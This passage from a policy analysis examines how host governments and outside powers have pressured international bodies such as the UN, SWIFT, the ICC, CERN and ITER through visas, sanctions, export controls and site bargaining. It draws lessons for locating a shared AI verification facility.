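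Burhan's case is the hardest for anyone who thinks a host should never bargain with access, because a truce in Sudan could have saved many lives and a speech in New York seems a small thing to risk for it. But the agreement has no exception for good causes, and if it had one, the host would decide which causes were good. A government hosting a verifier could likewise find a respectable reason, such as securing a prisoner's release, to delay an inspector's visa just when she was due to examine its own data centres.

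### Why the UN rarely gets further than a protest

The UN has a standing committee on relations with the host country, where delegations can raise complaints such as refused visas and travel limits. The United States, as the host, is a member. The committee adopted its 2025 report by consensus (Michail, 2025, *Statement by the Chair*). Consensus gives the report some weight because the host has accepted it, but it also lets the host resist any wording that finds it in breach.

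Arbitration under section 21 would not require American agreement on the result, but the Secretary-General would have to start a legal fight with the UN's host and a major funder. The United States has discouraged the idea. According to UN coverage of an earlier debate, its representative called demands for more formal dispute resolution inappropriate, unjustified and counterproductive, and preferred to settle problems through dialogue. Even a quick arbitration would probably finish after the meeting an excluded delegate wanted to attend.

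A verifier's treaty could address visa delays by giving inspectors long-term visas in advance and requiring the host to win before a tribunal to cancel one. The host could still ignore the treaty, but it would have to turn away inspectors with valid visas, which is harder to pass off as an administrative delay.

### A host at war with a member

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, is an international physics laboratory that the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956. In February 2022 Russia, the host state, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a member it was supposed to receive as a partner.

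A host that attacks a member can damage an organisation without using any of its four powers. Even if Russia had issued every visa and left the institute at Dubna alone, Ukraine could not reasonably have sent scientists to work there or money for Russia to spend. Other members that support Ukraine face a milder form of the same choice. The institute cannot move, because its accelerators are at Dubna, and no headquarters agreement can make the host's territory safe for its enemy's citizens. An unhappy member's only remedy is to leave, in which case the host loses a partner but keeps the equipment.

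The UN kept working through the American war with Iran partly because each state needs only a few diplomats in New York for the Assembly. A verifier would need engineers from both rivals on site every day, so a crisis could leave it without one side's engineers when each rival most wanted to know what the other was doing.

### Do hosts restrain themselves?

On a favourable reading, hosts behave well because they value having the organisation there. The UN's presence gives the United States prestige, influence and easy access to the world's diplomats, which it could lose by abusing its position. The Toda Peace Institute takes roughly this view of the past, when Washington usually let even its adversaries attend and refused visas only in exceptional cases, but it sees the refusal of visas to Palestinians in 2025 as a shift towards coercion. Pezeshkian's visit is good evidence of restraint,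 since few governments would admit the president of a country they were fighting.

On a less favourable reading, hosts comply only when little is at stake. The United States gave up little by admitting Pezeshkian, because his visit was brief, he could not travel freely, and the visit may have helped contacts between the two governments. But the treaty did not stop Washington from using visas to press for Mansour's withdrawal from the race or for a truce in Sudan. According to United Nations coverage of a 2021 debate, many delegations were already complaining that visa and travel restrictions depended on the host's relations with their governments.

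As the UN's host, the United States seems to show restraint where abuse would threaten the seat, and much less where it would not. It has not tried to evict the UN, and the headquarters agreement leaves any decision to move the seat to the UN itself. Nor has the United States cut the building's electricity. In 1947 it promised to treat the UN's needs during an interruption in supply as equal to those of essential American agencies, which is much more than France promised ESA. Using either power would harm all the members at once and could drive the organisation away. A visa refusal harms one member, and the others have little reason to leave over it.

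A host would face different incentives if the verifier had two main members. Keeping out the other side's inspectors would disable half of the verification, and the excluded rival could respond by suspending checks on its own soil. That threat should deter a host that wants the agreement to last, but it would not deter one that has decided to break it.

### Pressure that leaves no record

The public cases are a poor sample of how hosts behave. The threat against Mansour became public only because somebody leaked a cable. Otherwise, outsiders would have seen only a diplomat change his mind about a minor post. Hosts can also read an organisation's communications without being noticed. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences. Inviolability should have ruled this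 out, but the UN could not protest against surveillance it had not detected.

Counting only public cases makes threats look less effective than they are. Suppose a host privately threatens ten delegations. Seven give in, and nothing becomes public. Three resist and publicly lose their visas. A researcher would find three threats and no successes, although seven of the ten threats had worked.

News coverage is also biased against the host, because news outlets rarely report visas that arrive on time. In United Nations coverage of a 2023 debate, one speaker welcomed faster processing and a fall in visa problems. News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026) reports that a 2025 Assembly resolution expressed serious concern about several cases but noted a relative decrease in the percentage of visas not issued, without giving a figure. Even a precise figure would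 leave out delegates who never applied because they expected a refusal.

A verifier's members could detect some of this pressure by requiring the host to log every visa application, with its date and outcome, in a register open to them all. A sudden run of delays for one side's inspectors would then show up within weeks. The register would not record a private threat, or an inspector's decision to drop a question after being threatened.

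## Who besides the host can stop a facility?

A host-state agreement binds only the host and the organisation. It does not bind the banks, software companies and equipment makers that a facility depends on, or the other governments that could order those companies to stop serving it. The United States has put this kind of pressure on two bodies in western Europe: SWIFT, a company without treaty immunity, and the International Criminal Court, which has immunity in its host state.

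### How the US Treasury reached SWIFT's data

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks. It is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, with its head office near Brussels. It has no headquarters agreement, so any state where it keeps equipment can apply its ordinary law to that equipment.

In 2001 SWIFT had two operating centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. Each stored a copy of every message as a precaution against breakdowns, including messages about payments within Europe. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury served the Virginia centre with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge. The Treasury did not need power over the Dutch centre, because the same messages were in Virginia. SWIFT complied, but negotiated limits on how the Treasury could search the data.

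*The New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. Later that year, European data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European law. SWIFT had therefore risked penalties in the United States if it refused and in Europe if it complied.

SWIFT responded by moving the copies. It added a centre in Switzerland, and from January 2010 it stored intra-European messages only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, out of reach of a subpoena in Virginia. The Treasury now needed European consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, but a second took effect that August. Under it, SWIFT must supply the data once Europol, the EU's police agency, has confirmed that the American request is necessary for counter-terrorism and as narrow as possible.

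Moving the copies only made American access conditional, and the conditions were weak in practice. Europol's data protection supervisors found in 2011 that Europol had approved the American requests even though they were too general to check properly.

A verifier with a backup site would have the same weakness if only its main host had granted it immunity. Both hosts would need to make the archives inviolable before any records were copied there.

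### Who could make SWIFT cut off a bank?

Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT requires control over the company, not just a copy of its data. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so the EU can directly order it to disconnect banks. In March 2012 the EU prohibited messaging services for Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them two days later. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks. It added Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in June. The EU left Gazprombank connected because it handled payments for Russian gas that Europe still needed.

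The United States could not give SWIFT such an order, but it could threaten the company. Before the EU acted in 2012, a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT and its directors.

American pressure was clearer in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. By then SWIFT had reconnected many Iranian banks, and no EU law required it to cut them off. The EU had extended its Blocking Statute to the American sanctions on Iran, and the statute forbids European companies to comply with the sanctions it covers. SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks that November. It cited the stability of the financial system, but Washington had threatened to penalise it, and many of the banks that own SWIFT cannot do business without dollars.

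| Aim | What gave the government power | How it acted |
|---|---|---|
| US: read messages, 2001–2009 | A copy of every message in Virginia | Subpoena |
| US: read messages within Europe, from 2010 | No copy on American soil | Request under an agreement with the EU |
| EU: cut off Iranian and Russian banks, 2012 and 2022 | The company itself | Binding regulation |
| US: cut off Iranian banks, 2018 | SWIFT's and its owners' need for American business | Threat of sanctions |

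### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The Netherlands protects its premises and staff under a headquarters agreement. The United States is not a member of the court and owes it no such protection. It objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

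In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising sanctions, and the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In August it sanctioned others, including two judges and two deputy prosecutors, according to JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025). AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports that a year later the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer.

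ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that the United States has sanctioned 13 current and former court staff. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a specialist blog post, cites a US government count of 17 "persons". The US sanctions order also covers outsiders who help the court, which probably explains the difference. In 2025 the United States used the order against a UN human rights expert and three Palestinian organisations.

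The sanctions work through a list that the US Treasury keeps. American people and companies must freeze the property of anyone on it and stop doing business with them. Many foreign banks do the same, because they need American banks to process dollar payments and could face penalties. So a judge in The Hague can lose her bank card even though her immunity protects her from arrest there.

The sanctions also disrupted judges' lives, according to a *New York Times* article headlined "No Amazon, No Gmail" that Currier (2026) quotes. Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor has lost access to his email* quotes a news report that American employees of the court heard they risked arrest if they went home, and that some non-governmental organisations stopped working with the court.

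On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to continue the campaign to dismantle it "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). On the same day the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. One covers certain transactions with the court, one covers telecommunications and business software, one covers pensions and one covers detainees, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026).

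It is less clear how long the court can keep its American suppliers. ABC News reports that American companies have six months to wind down their business with it. But Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, reports in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that a Dutch newspaper found the software licence has no end date. Both reports could be right if the deadline applies only to other kinds of business. Even a licence without an end date gives the court little security, because the Treasury can revoke it.

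### What the sanctions changed

By early December 2026 the sanctions had slowed the court's work but not stopped it. According to ABC News, a project to provide medical services to victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew. The court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague. Seven countries had announced their withdrawal from the court within a year, and Chad cited the United States in its decision.

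The pressure also extended to the court's mandate. Talking points circulating among member states' diplomats included narrowing the court's jurisdiction and ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. The Netherlands could not have demanded such changes under its headquarters agreement. *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that on 7 December the 125 members unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington aimed at softening or delaying the sanctions.

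In this case the host has been trying to protect the organisation. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said finding a way to maintain the court's payments was "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). That article gives March as the expected start of the sanctions measures, although a six-month period from 9 October would end in April. In December Berendsen urged the other members to prepare practical measures to keep the court running (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions*, 2026). Three of the court's judges are also suing the US government over the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

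Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to use the Blocking Statute to protect the court before the wind-down licence expires. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* doubts that this would achieve much, because the EU cannot make companies value European law above access to American markets. SWIFT's actions in 2018 support this view. The statute might still help a company that wanted to keep serving the court and needed a legal reason to give its American partners.

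### The prosecutor's email and the court's software

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. heise online's *Criminal Court* repeats the report and its description of the court as heavily dependent on suppliers like Microsoft.

Microsoft disputed this. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The company also claimed that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. But a Microsoft spokesperson referred to a process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

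These statements can all be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while one official lost his account. They don't establish who disconnected him, but that matters little for a verifier, because an American company that serves a person under sanctions risks penalties. Either the company has to end the service or its customer has to leave first.

The court then decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* attributes the news to *Handelsblatt*, and TechSpot reports that the court confirmed it. The Russian newspaper Ведомости reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had stopped working with the court altogether (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*, 2026), but this is unconfirmed.

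European suppliers can withdraw too. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to Карымова. A supplier outside the United States can still depend on American customers, banks or components. A verifier would be safer owning its software and having staff who can maintain it, so the software keeps working if a supplier withdraws.

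A verifier would have one advantage over the ICC because the United States, which never joined the court, would be a party to the verifier's treaty. The treaty could forbid members to sanction the verifier, its staff or its suppliers. The ban would also need to cover threats, since ProcoliX left before the United States had sanctioned the court itself.

### CERN's break with Russia

CERN's Council, not its host states, ended the laboratory's cooperation with Russia. Russia was an observer rather than a member, and its scientists worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement. The Council suspended that status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2023 it confirmed that it would not renew the agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN.

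Switzerland has promised to admit CERN's staff and guests, whatever its relations with their governments. But the promise covers only people CERN wants to bring in, so it did not help those CERN no longer wanted. France and Switzerland took part in the decision to exclude them, but had only two of the Council's 23 votes.

The break was only partial, because the Council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna despite Ukraine's objections. This let some scientists who worked in Russia continue. The Council had also let the Russian agreement run to its end date, which gave the experiments more than two years to replace Russian staff and equipment.

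A verifier could not let a majority of its members exclude one rival's inspectors in this way. If most members were American allies, they could vote to end China's access without any action by the host. But requiring unanimity for every decision would let a state that had broken the agreement block any response. The treaty could give both main rivals a right to have inspectors on site while the agreement is in force, and leave budgets and routine appointments to a majority.

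### Parts and money at ITER

Russia remained a full member of ITER after invading Ukraine, and the ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. About a year after the invasion, Russia delivered one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets. But any member can delay the project by failing to send what it owes.

Article 8 of the treaty, printed in full in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets members contribute components, equipment, materials and seconded staff as well as cash. Contributing parts keeps much of the money in each member's own industry, but if a member withholds a part, cash from another country cannot quickly replace it.

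Article 20 gives members a lawful reason to withhold parts, because under it nothing in the treaty requires them to transfer material, equipment or technology "contrary to national export control or related laws". It does not limit this to the laws in force when they signed, so a member could tighten its export controls and then withhold a component without breaching the treaty. Members must consult one another about such problems, and any party to a dispute can request mediation, which should end within 90 days. But the mediator can only recommend a solution, and arbitration requires both sides' agreement.

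Parliaments that control the budget can also delay a project. In December 2007, weeks after President Bush gave ITER immunities in the United States, Congress cut nearly all of the roughly $160 million his administration had requested for the project in 2008. The cut was part of a domestic budget dispute, not an attempt to influence ITER. A verifier could protect itself by collecting several years' contributions in advance and holding them in more than one currency and country.

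### Chips for a jointly run centre

Export controls on chips would probably give the United States its strongest leverage over a verifier outside its territory. The verifier might need thousands of advanced chips, for example to repeat parts of a company's training run to check that the company described it truthfully. American companies design most of the best chips, and the United States also claims control over many chips made abroad with American technology.

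A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends these controls to how data centres use chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to, or for, Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

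The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 would reach it.

Suppose the United States and China built a joint centre in Singapore with 5,000 H100s and used half of them to check Chinese companies' training runs. Those 2,500 chips would have a combined performance of about 39.5 million, more than three times the threshold. China could argue that the rule did not apply, because the computing power served the verifier and not the companies. An American official could reply that the verifier was running the companies' models for them, especially if the companies' engineers helped set up the tests.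 Without an explicit exemption, the US government would decide which reading to enforce.

Several details of the rule would matter to such a centre:

- The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data between them. If a verifier had a second site to protect it from its host, the two sites could count as one.
- A licence can become necessary after delivery if the chips' use changes. A centre that began by checking American companies might need one before it turned to Chinese companies.
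- Putting controlled American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, however small the American share of its value.
- The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned users.

The policy has also changed quickly. Baker McKenzie reports that in January 2026 the United States began to review some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop existing services. The November rule gave operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. A verifier meant to last for decades could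 not rely on rules that change this often.

Export controls work more slowly than a host cutting off the electricity. The United States could not use them to switch off chips already running in Singapore, though it could threaten the operator with penalties and refuse to supply replacements. The centre could keep working for some time with spares, but it would fall behind as AI companies moved to newer chips and larger training runs.

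China could reduce American leverage by supplying its own chips, but the United States would then worry about hidden functions in Chinese hardware, just as China would about American hardware. If the facility used both kinds, each rival would supply part of the hardware, but checking would be harder because different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

The verifier's treaty should therefore reverse ITER's rule and require members to supply agreed equipment even if their export controls later change. The United States could also deliver the chips and several years of spares before inspections began. The United States would probably agree to this only if the treaty stopped China from taking the chips for its own use once the agreement ended.

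## How were the sites of CERN and ITER chosen, and what did the hosts pay?

CERN and ITER each had more than one technically suitable site, so governments chose largely on political grounds. To host CERN, Switzerland provided a plot of land and paid an ordinary member's share of the costs. Europe won ITER only by agreeing to pay nearly half the construction cost and giving Japan, the losing bidder, extra contracts, posts and research money.

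### Geneva against Arnhem

In 1952 the council planning CERN had four offers: Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, and Longjumeau near Paris. A group led by Kowarski compared the sites using the local authorities' answers to a standard questionnaire (Kowarski 1961, *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*). When the council met in Amsterdam that October, everyone agreed after a day of presentations that all four sites met the technical requirements, according to *CERN* (2024), a short history by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics.

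Niels Bohr, the elder statesman of European physics, wanted CERN in Copenhagen. Critics thought the city cold, remote and too closely tied to Bohr, and the British, who had at first supported him, decided it was too close to Russia. Denmark withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became a European centre for theory. The council agreed to keep CERN's theorists there for about three years, until Geneva had its essential buildings and equipment. France then withdrew its proposed site, Longjumeau, mainly because many countries wanted a smaller and less dominant host.

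France and Italy then backed Geneva, while Britain, Germany and the northern countries preferred Arnhem. Jan Hendrik Bannier, a Dutch delegate, recalled thirty years later that the French would have walked away if the fight had gone on much longer, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project. The Dutch withdrew their bid, and the minutes record a unanimous decision for Geneva.

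CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to its central location, Switzerland's wartime neutrality and the international organisations already in the city. *CERN and Switzerland* (Swiss Academy of Sciences, 2024) adds the beauty of the surroundings. These advantages did not persuade Arnhem's supporters. If Bannier was right, Geneva won because France was more willing to abandon the project than the Netherlands was.

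### What Swiss neutrality settled

Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, finds that being a likely site for CERN gave the Swiss government "considerable leverage" over what kind of laboratory it would be. The foreign ministry insisted that Switzerland would take part only if CERN was open to every European country, including those in the Soviet bloc, and did no secret or military work. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, was prepared to give up hosting the laboratory if it became an organisation of the Western bloc.

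Britain instead proposed to exclude Eastern Europe and admit the Commonwealth and the United States. France found a compromise under which any country could apply to join but each existing member could veto it. Poland could therefore apply, but in practice it could not join. Switzerland got more of what it wanted on secrecy, because the founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

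The choice of Geneva for CERN is weak evidence that hostile powers would agree on a neutral host, because CERN's founders were not Cold War enemies. They were eleven Western European states and Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc. Kowarski records that the organisers invited all of UNESCO's European members to the conference of December 1951, but the countries of Eastern Europe did not respond. CERN's neutrality mattered more to Switzerland itself, which needed to show its own citizens and the Soviet bloc that it had not joined the Western side.

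Switzerland could call CERN neutral partly because CERN kept no secrets. A shared verifier would need to keep its members' secrets, so a neutral host government would have to defend it to voters on other grounds.

### The vote of 1953

Geneva's Communist party tried to stop the laboratory with a popular initiative, a proposal that goes to a public vote if enough citizens sign it. The initiative would have banned international nuclear physics institutes from the canton. *1954 : le CERN s’installe à Meyrin* (Archives de la commune de Meyrin, 2023) lists the main fears as dangerous emissions, bombing in a future war and, above all, the loss of Swiss neutrality. Supporters replied that the research would be purely scientific, and that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city.

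Some non-Communists also opposed CERN. William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva, thought it was not worth the risk. According to geneve-int.ch's *CERN*, a chapter in a history of international Geneva, he asked whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory if Switzerland had hosted such an institute in partnership with Germany. The equivalent worry today would be that hosting a verifier could make a small country a target in a war between the verifier's main members.

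The canton voted on 28 and 29 June 1953 and rejected the ban by 16,539 votes to 7,332 (about 69% to 31%). The ban won fewer votes than the 7,634 signatures its supporters had collected. Meyrin's municipal council had already supported the laboratory by 13 votes to 1. CERN's founders signed the convention in Paris on 1 July.

Geneva voted before construction began. If it had refused, the council would have lost some months and could have gone back to Arnhem. A vote twenty years later would have threatened machines that could not be moved.

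Switzerland paid little extra to host CERN. It promised 4.5 million (3.75%) of the 120 million Swiss francs needed for equipment and buildings, and a similar share of the running costs. The canton and the federal government also set aside the land. Strasser quotes a physicist who predicted that membership could be an "excellent deal" because Swiss firms might earn more from selling equipment to CERN than the government contributed.

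### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Four sites initially competed to host ITER. According to ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015), a group of Canadian industrialists and academics offered a site at Clarington, near Toronto, in April 2001. Spain proposed Vandellòs, on its Mediterranean coast, and France proposed Cadarache. Japan proposed Rokkasho, a nuclear industrial site in the north of its main island.

European ministers chose Cadarache over Vandellòs in November 2003, and Spain received the agency that would manage Europe's contributions of parts. The Canadian group withdrew the next month, leaving Cadarache and one Japanese site. The six members split evenly between them. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reports that China and Russia supported the European Union's bid, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's.

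Ministers met at Reston, near Washington, just before Christmas 2003 and announced that they had two excellent sites and needed more time. Over the next year, critics of Cadarache pointed out that it was about 100 kilometres from the port where the largest components would arrive, and experts debated the earthquake risk. These arguments could not settle the choice because both sites were good enough. Each side tried to win over one of the other's supporters, but as ITER (2025) notes in an anniversary account, a four-to-two vote would have been a poor start for a project that depended on parts from every member.

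Two moves in late 2004 helped to end the deadlock. The European Union suggested that it could build ITER with China and Russia alone, which ITER's account calls "part threat, part actual prospect". In the same month, European ministers authorised negotiators to offer money for related fusion research outside ITER. These moves increased both Japan's risk of being left out of the project and its reward for conceding.

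The two sides then agreed on what the host would pay before they agreed on which of them would host. The European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005), which their chief negotiators completed on 5 May, refers only to "the Host" and "the non-Host". Settling the terms first works well when the winner is uncertain, because a bidder who might lose has a reason to make the loser's terms generous. Here, both sides probably knew who would win. Yomiuri Shimbun (2005), a Japanese newspaper, reported that Tokyo was already preparing to give up its bid.

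Japan found it harder to concede in public. AFP's *Japan To Ask EU To 'Joint Host' Revolutionary Nuclear Reactor* (2005) cites a Japanese press report that the government wanted the title of "joint host" because it feared that Aomori, the prefecture around Rokkasho, might otherwise refuse to store spent nuclear fuel. All six ITER members met in Moscow on 28 June 2005 and agreed on Cadarache. ITER's team leader, Yasuo Shimomura, said that Japan had conceded because more delay would have harmed both ITER and fusion research.

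### What each side received

| Subject | Europe, as host | Japan, as non-host |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | Pays 50%, plus the cost of preparing the site | Pays 10%, like the other members |
| Contracts for parts | Gives up a tenth of the total from its own share | Supplies 20% |
| Staff | Provides 40% | Provides 20% |
| Leadership | Supports a suitable Japanese candidate for director-general | Nominates the candidate |
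| Council meetings | Shares them with Japan | Hosts a significant number |
| Parallel research in Japan | Contributes €339 million | Contributes the same amount and hosts the projects |
| A later demonstration reactor | Supports Japan's bid if the project is international | May bid to host it |

The percentages changed when India joined in December 2005, because Europe's 50% and six shares of 10% would have added up to 110%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) explains that Europe would first pay five-elevenths of the construction cost, about 45%, and each other member one-eleventh, about 9%. The remaining tenth became a reserve that the Council could release only by a unanimous vote. Once the reactor is operating, Europe's share falls to 34%, while Japan and the United States each pay 13% and the other four members 10% each.

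France pays about a fifth of Europe's share of ITER's construction cost, or about 9% of the total. China and the United States each pay roughly the same amount.

On the original estimate of about €5 billion, the extra tenth of the contracts was worth up to €500 million to Japanese industry. Japanese firms had to make the parts in return, but the orders paid for jobs and expertise that European firms would otherwise have had. Europe's €339 million for research in Japan was closer to a direct payment. Japan also got the promised post of director-general. Kaname Ikeda was the nominee when the parties signed the ITER agreement, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*.

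The research money went to a programme called the Broader Approach. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists three projects, all in Japan: engineering work for a facility to test materials for fusion reactors, a fusion research centre, and the upgrade of a Japanese tokamak. The agreement ran for an initial ten years but could end early by mutual consent, if the ITER agreement ended, or if either party left ITER. Japan therefore had another reason to stay in ITER, and Europe had equipment and money in Japan that it would not want to lose in a quarrel.

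Europe also accepted less voting power than one might expect from its payments. Under the draft rules of 2006, it has three of the nine votes in ITER's Council during construction, and decisions without consensus need six. Europe therefore needs the support of three other members to carry a vote, and the other six members could together outvote it except on questions such as safety and licensing.

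Europe paid far more for ITER than Switzerland paid for CERN, partly because Japan was a stronger rival than the Netherlands, which had offered Arnhem for CERN. Both rivals had suitable sites, but Japan also had half the members' votes and the money to build, while the Netherlands could not risk losing France. In both contests, governments compensated some of the losers with work that could be done elsewhere: theoretical work for Copenhagen, an agency for Spain and research facilities for Japan. The parties to a shared verifier might compensate losing bidders with a second data centre or a laboratory for testing chips.

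### How the bargain changes after construction

Before construction, countries compete to host a facility and offer to pay. Once the members have built a tunnel or a reactor, they cannot move it, so the host can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon applied a related term, the obsolescing bargain, to foreign investment. For example, a government might offer a mining company low taxes to attract it, then raise them once the company had dug the mine.

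Suppose several states own an accelerator that would cost €15 billion to rebuild in another country, and they expect its remaining research to be worth more than that to them. If the host demands €14 billion over the machine's lifetime, they lose less by paying than by moving, but if it demands €16 billion, they should move. The host can therefore extract almost €15 billion. If the remaining research were worth only €6 billion to them, they would close the machine rather than pay more than €6 billion.

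Suppose the same states own a verifier whose building and power connection cost €1 billion and whose chips cost €4 billion. To move it, they would have to pay for another building, plus €0.5 billion for transport, new security checks and lost time. The host's maximum depends mainly on whether the states can take the chips with them.

| Invented facility | What the members lose by leaving | Most the host can demand |
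|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | A €15 billion machine | Just under €15 billion |
| Verifier, and the members take the chips | Building and moving costs | Just under €1.5 billion |
| Verifier, and the host keeps new chips | Building, moving costs and €4 billion of chips | Just under €5.5 billion |
| Verifier, and the host keeps chips now worth €1 billion | Building, moving costs and €1 billion of chips | Just under €2.5 billion |

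The last row assumes that the chips have lost three-quarters of their value because newer models are much faster. CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel has stayed useful for decades, but a data centre has to replace its chips every few years. Each time, the members can install the new chips in another country. They also have a reason to buy chips in small batches, so that the host never holds much new equipment at once.

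These figures are upper limits, and a real host would probably get less. It would lose jobs, contracts and prestige if the members left, so they might refuse its demands, expecting it to back down. The members can also foresee the problem and ask for payment or treaty protection before they build. Europe's large contribution to ITER partly protects the other members, because Europe would lose the most money if the project failed.

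The example also covers only money, and a verifier's host might have other aims. If moving the chips took six months, the members' ability to pay for the move would not deter a host that wanted to hide a violation for that long.

### What the hosts have actually asked for

Switzerland kept contributing to CERN after the first accelerators were built, when it should have raised its price if hosts used all the bargaining power that hold-up gives them. In 1958 the Swiss government asked parliament for another 1.65 million francs to complete CERN's cafeteria and meeting spaces. According to geneve-int.ch, Switzerland later gave CERN interest-free loans of 35 million francs for a building completed in 1996 and 11.5 million for an extension in 2010. France also provided land for CERN's expansion.

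The hosts have asked for control more often than money, as with CERN's radiation rules and ITER's nuclear licence. Meeting these demands can be expensive, but the hosts do not receive the money.

One explanation is that the hosts expected to negotiate again. CERN has repeatedly needed larger machines, and a host that exploited the members over one accelerator might not get the next. Both host governments also help fund the laboratory and gain from the contracts and scientists it attracts. At ITER, a delay that France caused would cost Europe more than any other member, and France would have to answer to its European partners as well as to China and the United States. A verifier would bring its host fewer such benefits, so its members should not assume that the host would show the same restraint.

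CERN has proposed a much larger successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts its cost at about €16 billion and reports that CERN faces difficult negotiations over funding. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) describes the science as settled but not the funding. CERN's new director-general, Mark Thomson, visited Bern in August, and Swiss research-policy institutions discussed the next stage of particle physics with CERN during the visit, according to E2's *CERN's new Director-General visits Bern* (2026).

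CERN could not easily build the collider elsewhere, because its laboratory, staff and existing accelerators are around Geneva. That should let France and Switzerland demand a lot in these talks in return for their consent. But the members have not yet put money into the new tunnel and can still refuse to build it. If they did, the hosts could lose much of what CERN would bring them in the long term, so they also have a reason to contribute more.

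Neither government is known to have demanded payment from the other members for the site. The pressure reported in 2026 has come from local people who want a say. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) describes a four-month public debate that France held under its national commission for such debates, covering the project's environmental and regional effects as well as the science. In October, *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* (Swissinfo, 2026) reported a similar demand on the Swiss side.

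These campaigns are more like the one in 1953 than like hold-up, in which a government demands money from the other members. Such a government will normally settle for some amount, but residents who object to a tunnel or a power line may not want money at all. A verifier's members should get local consent before they buy the chips, as CERN's founders did before they broke ground at Meyrin.

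## Where do existing treaty verifiers keep their data, laboratories and sensors?

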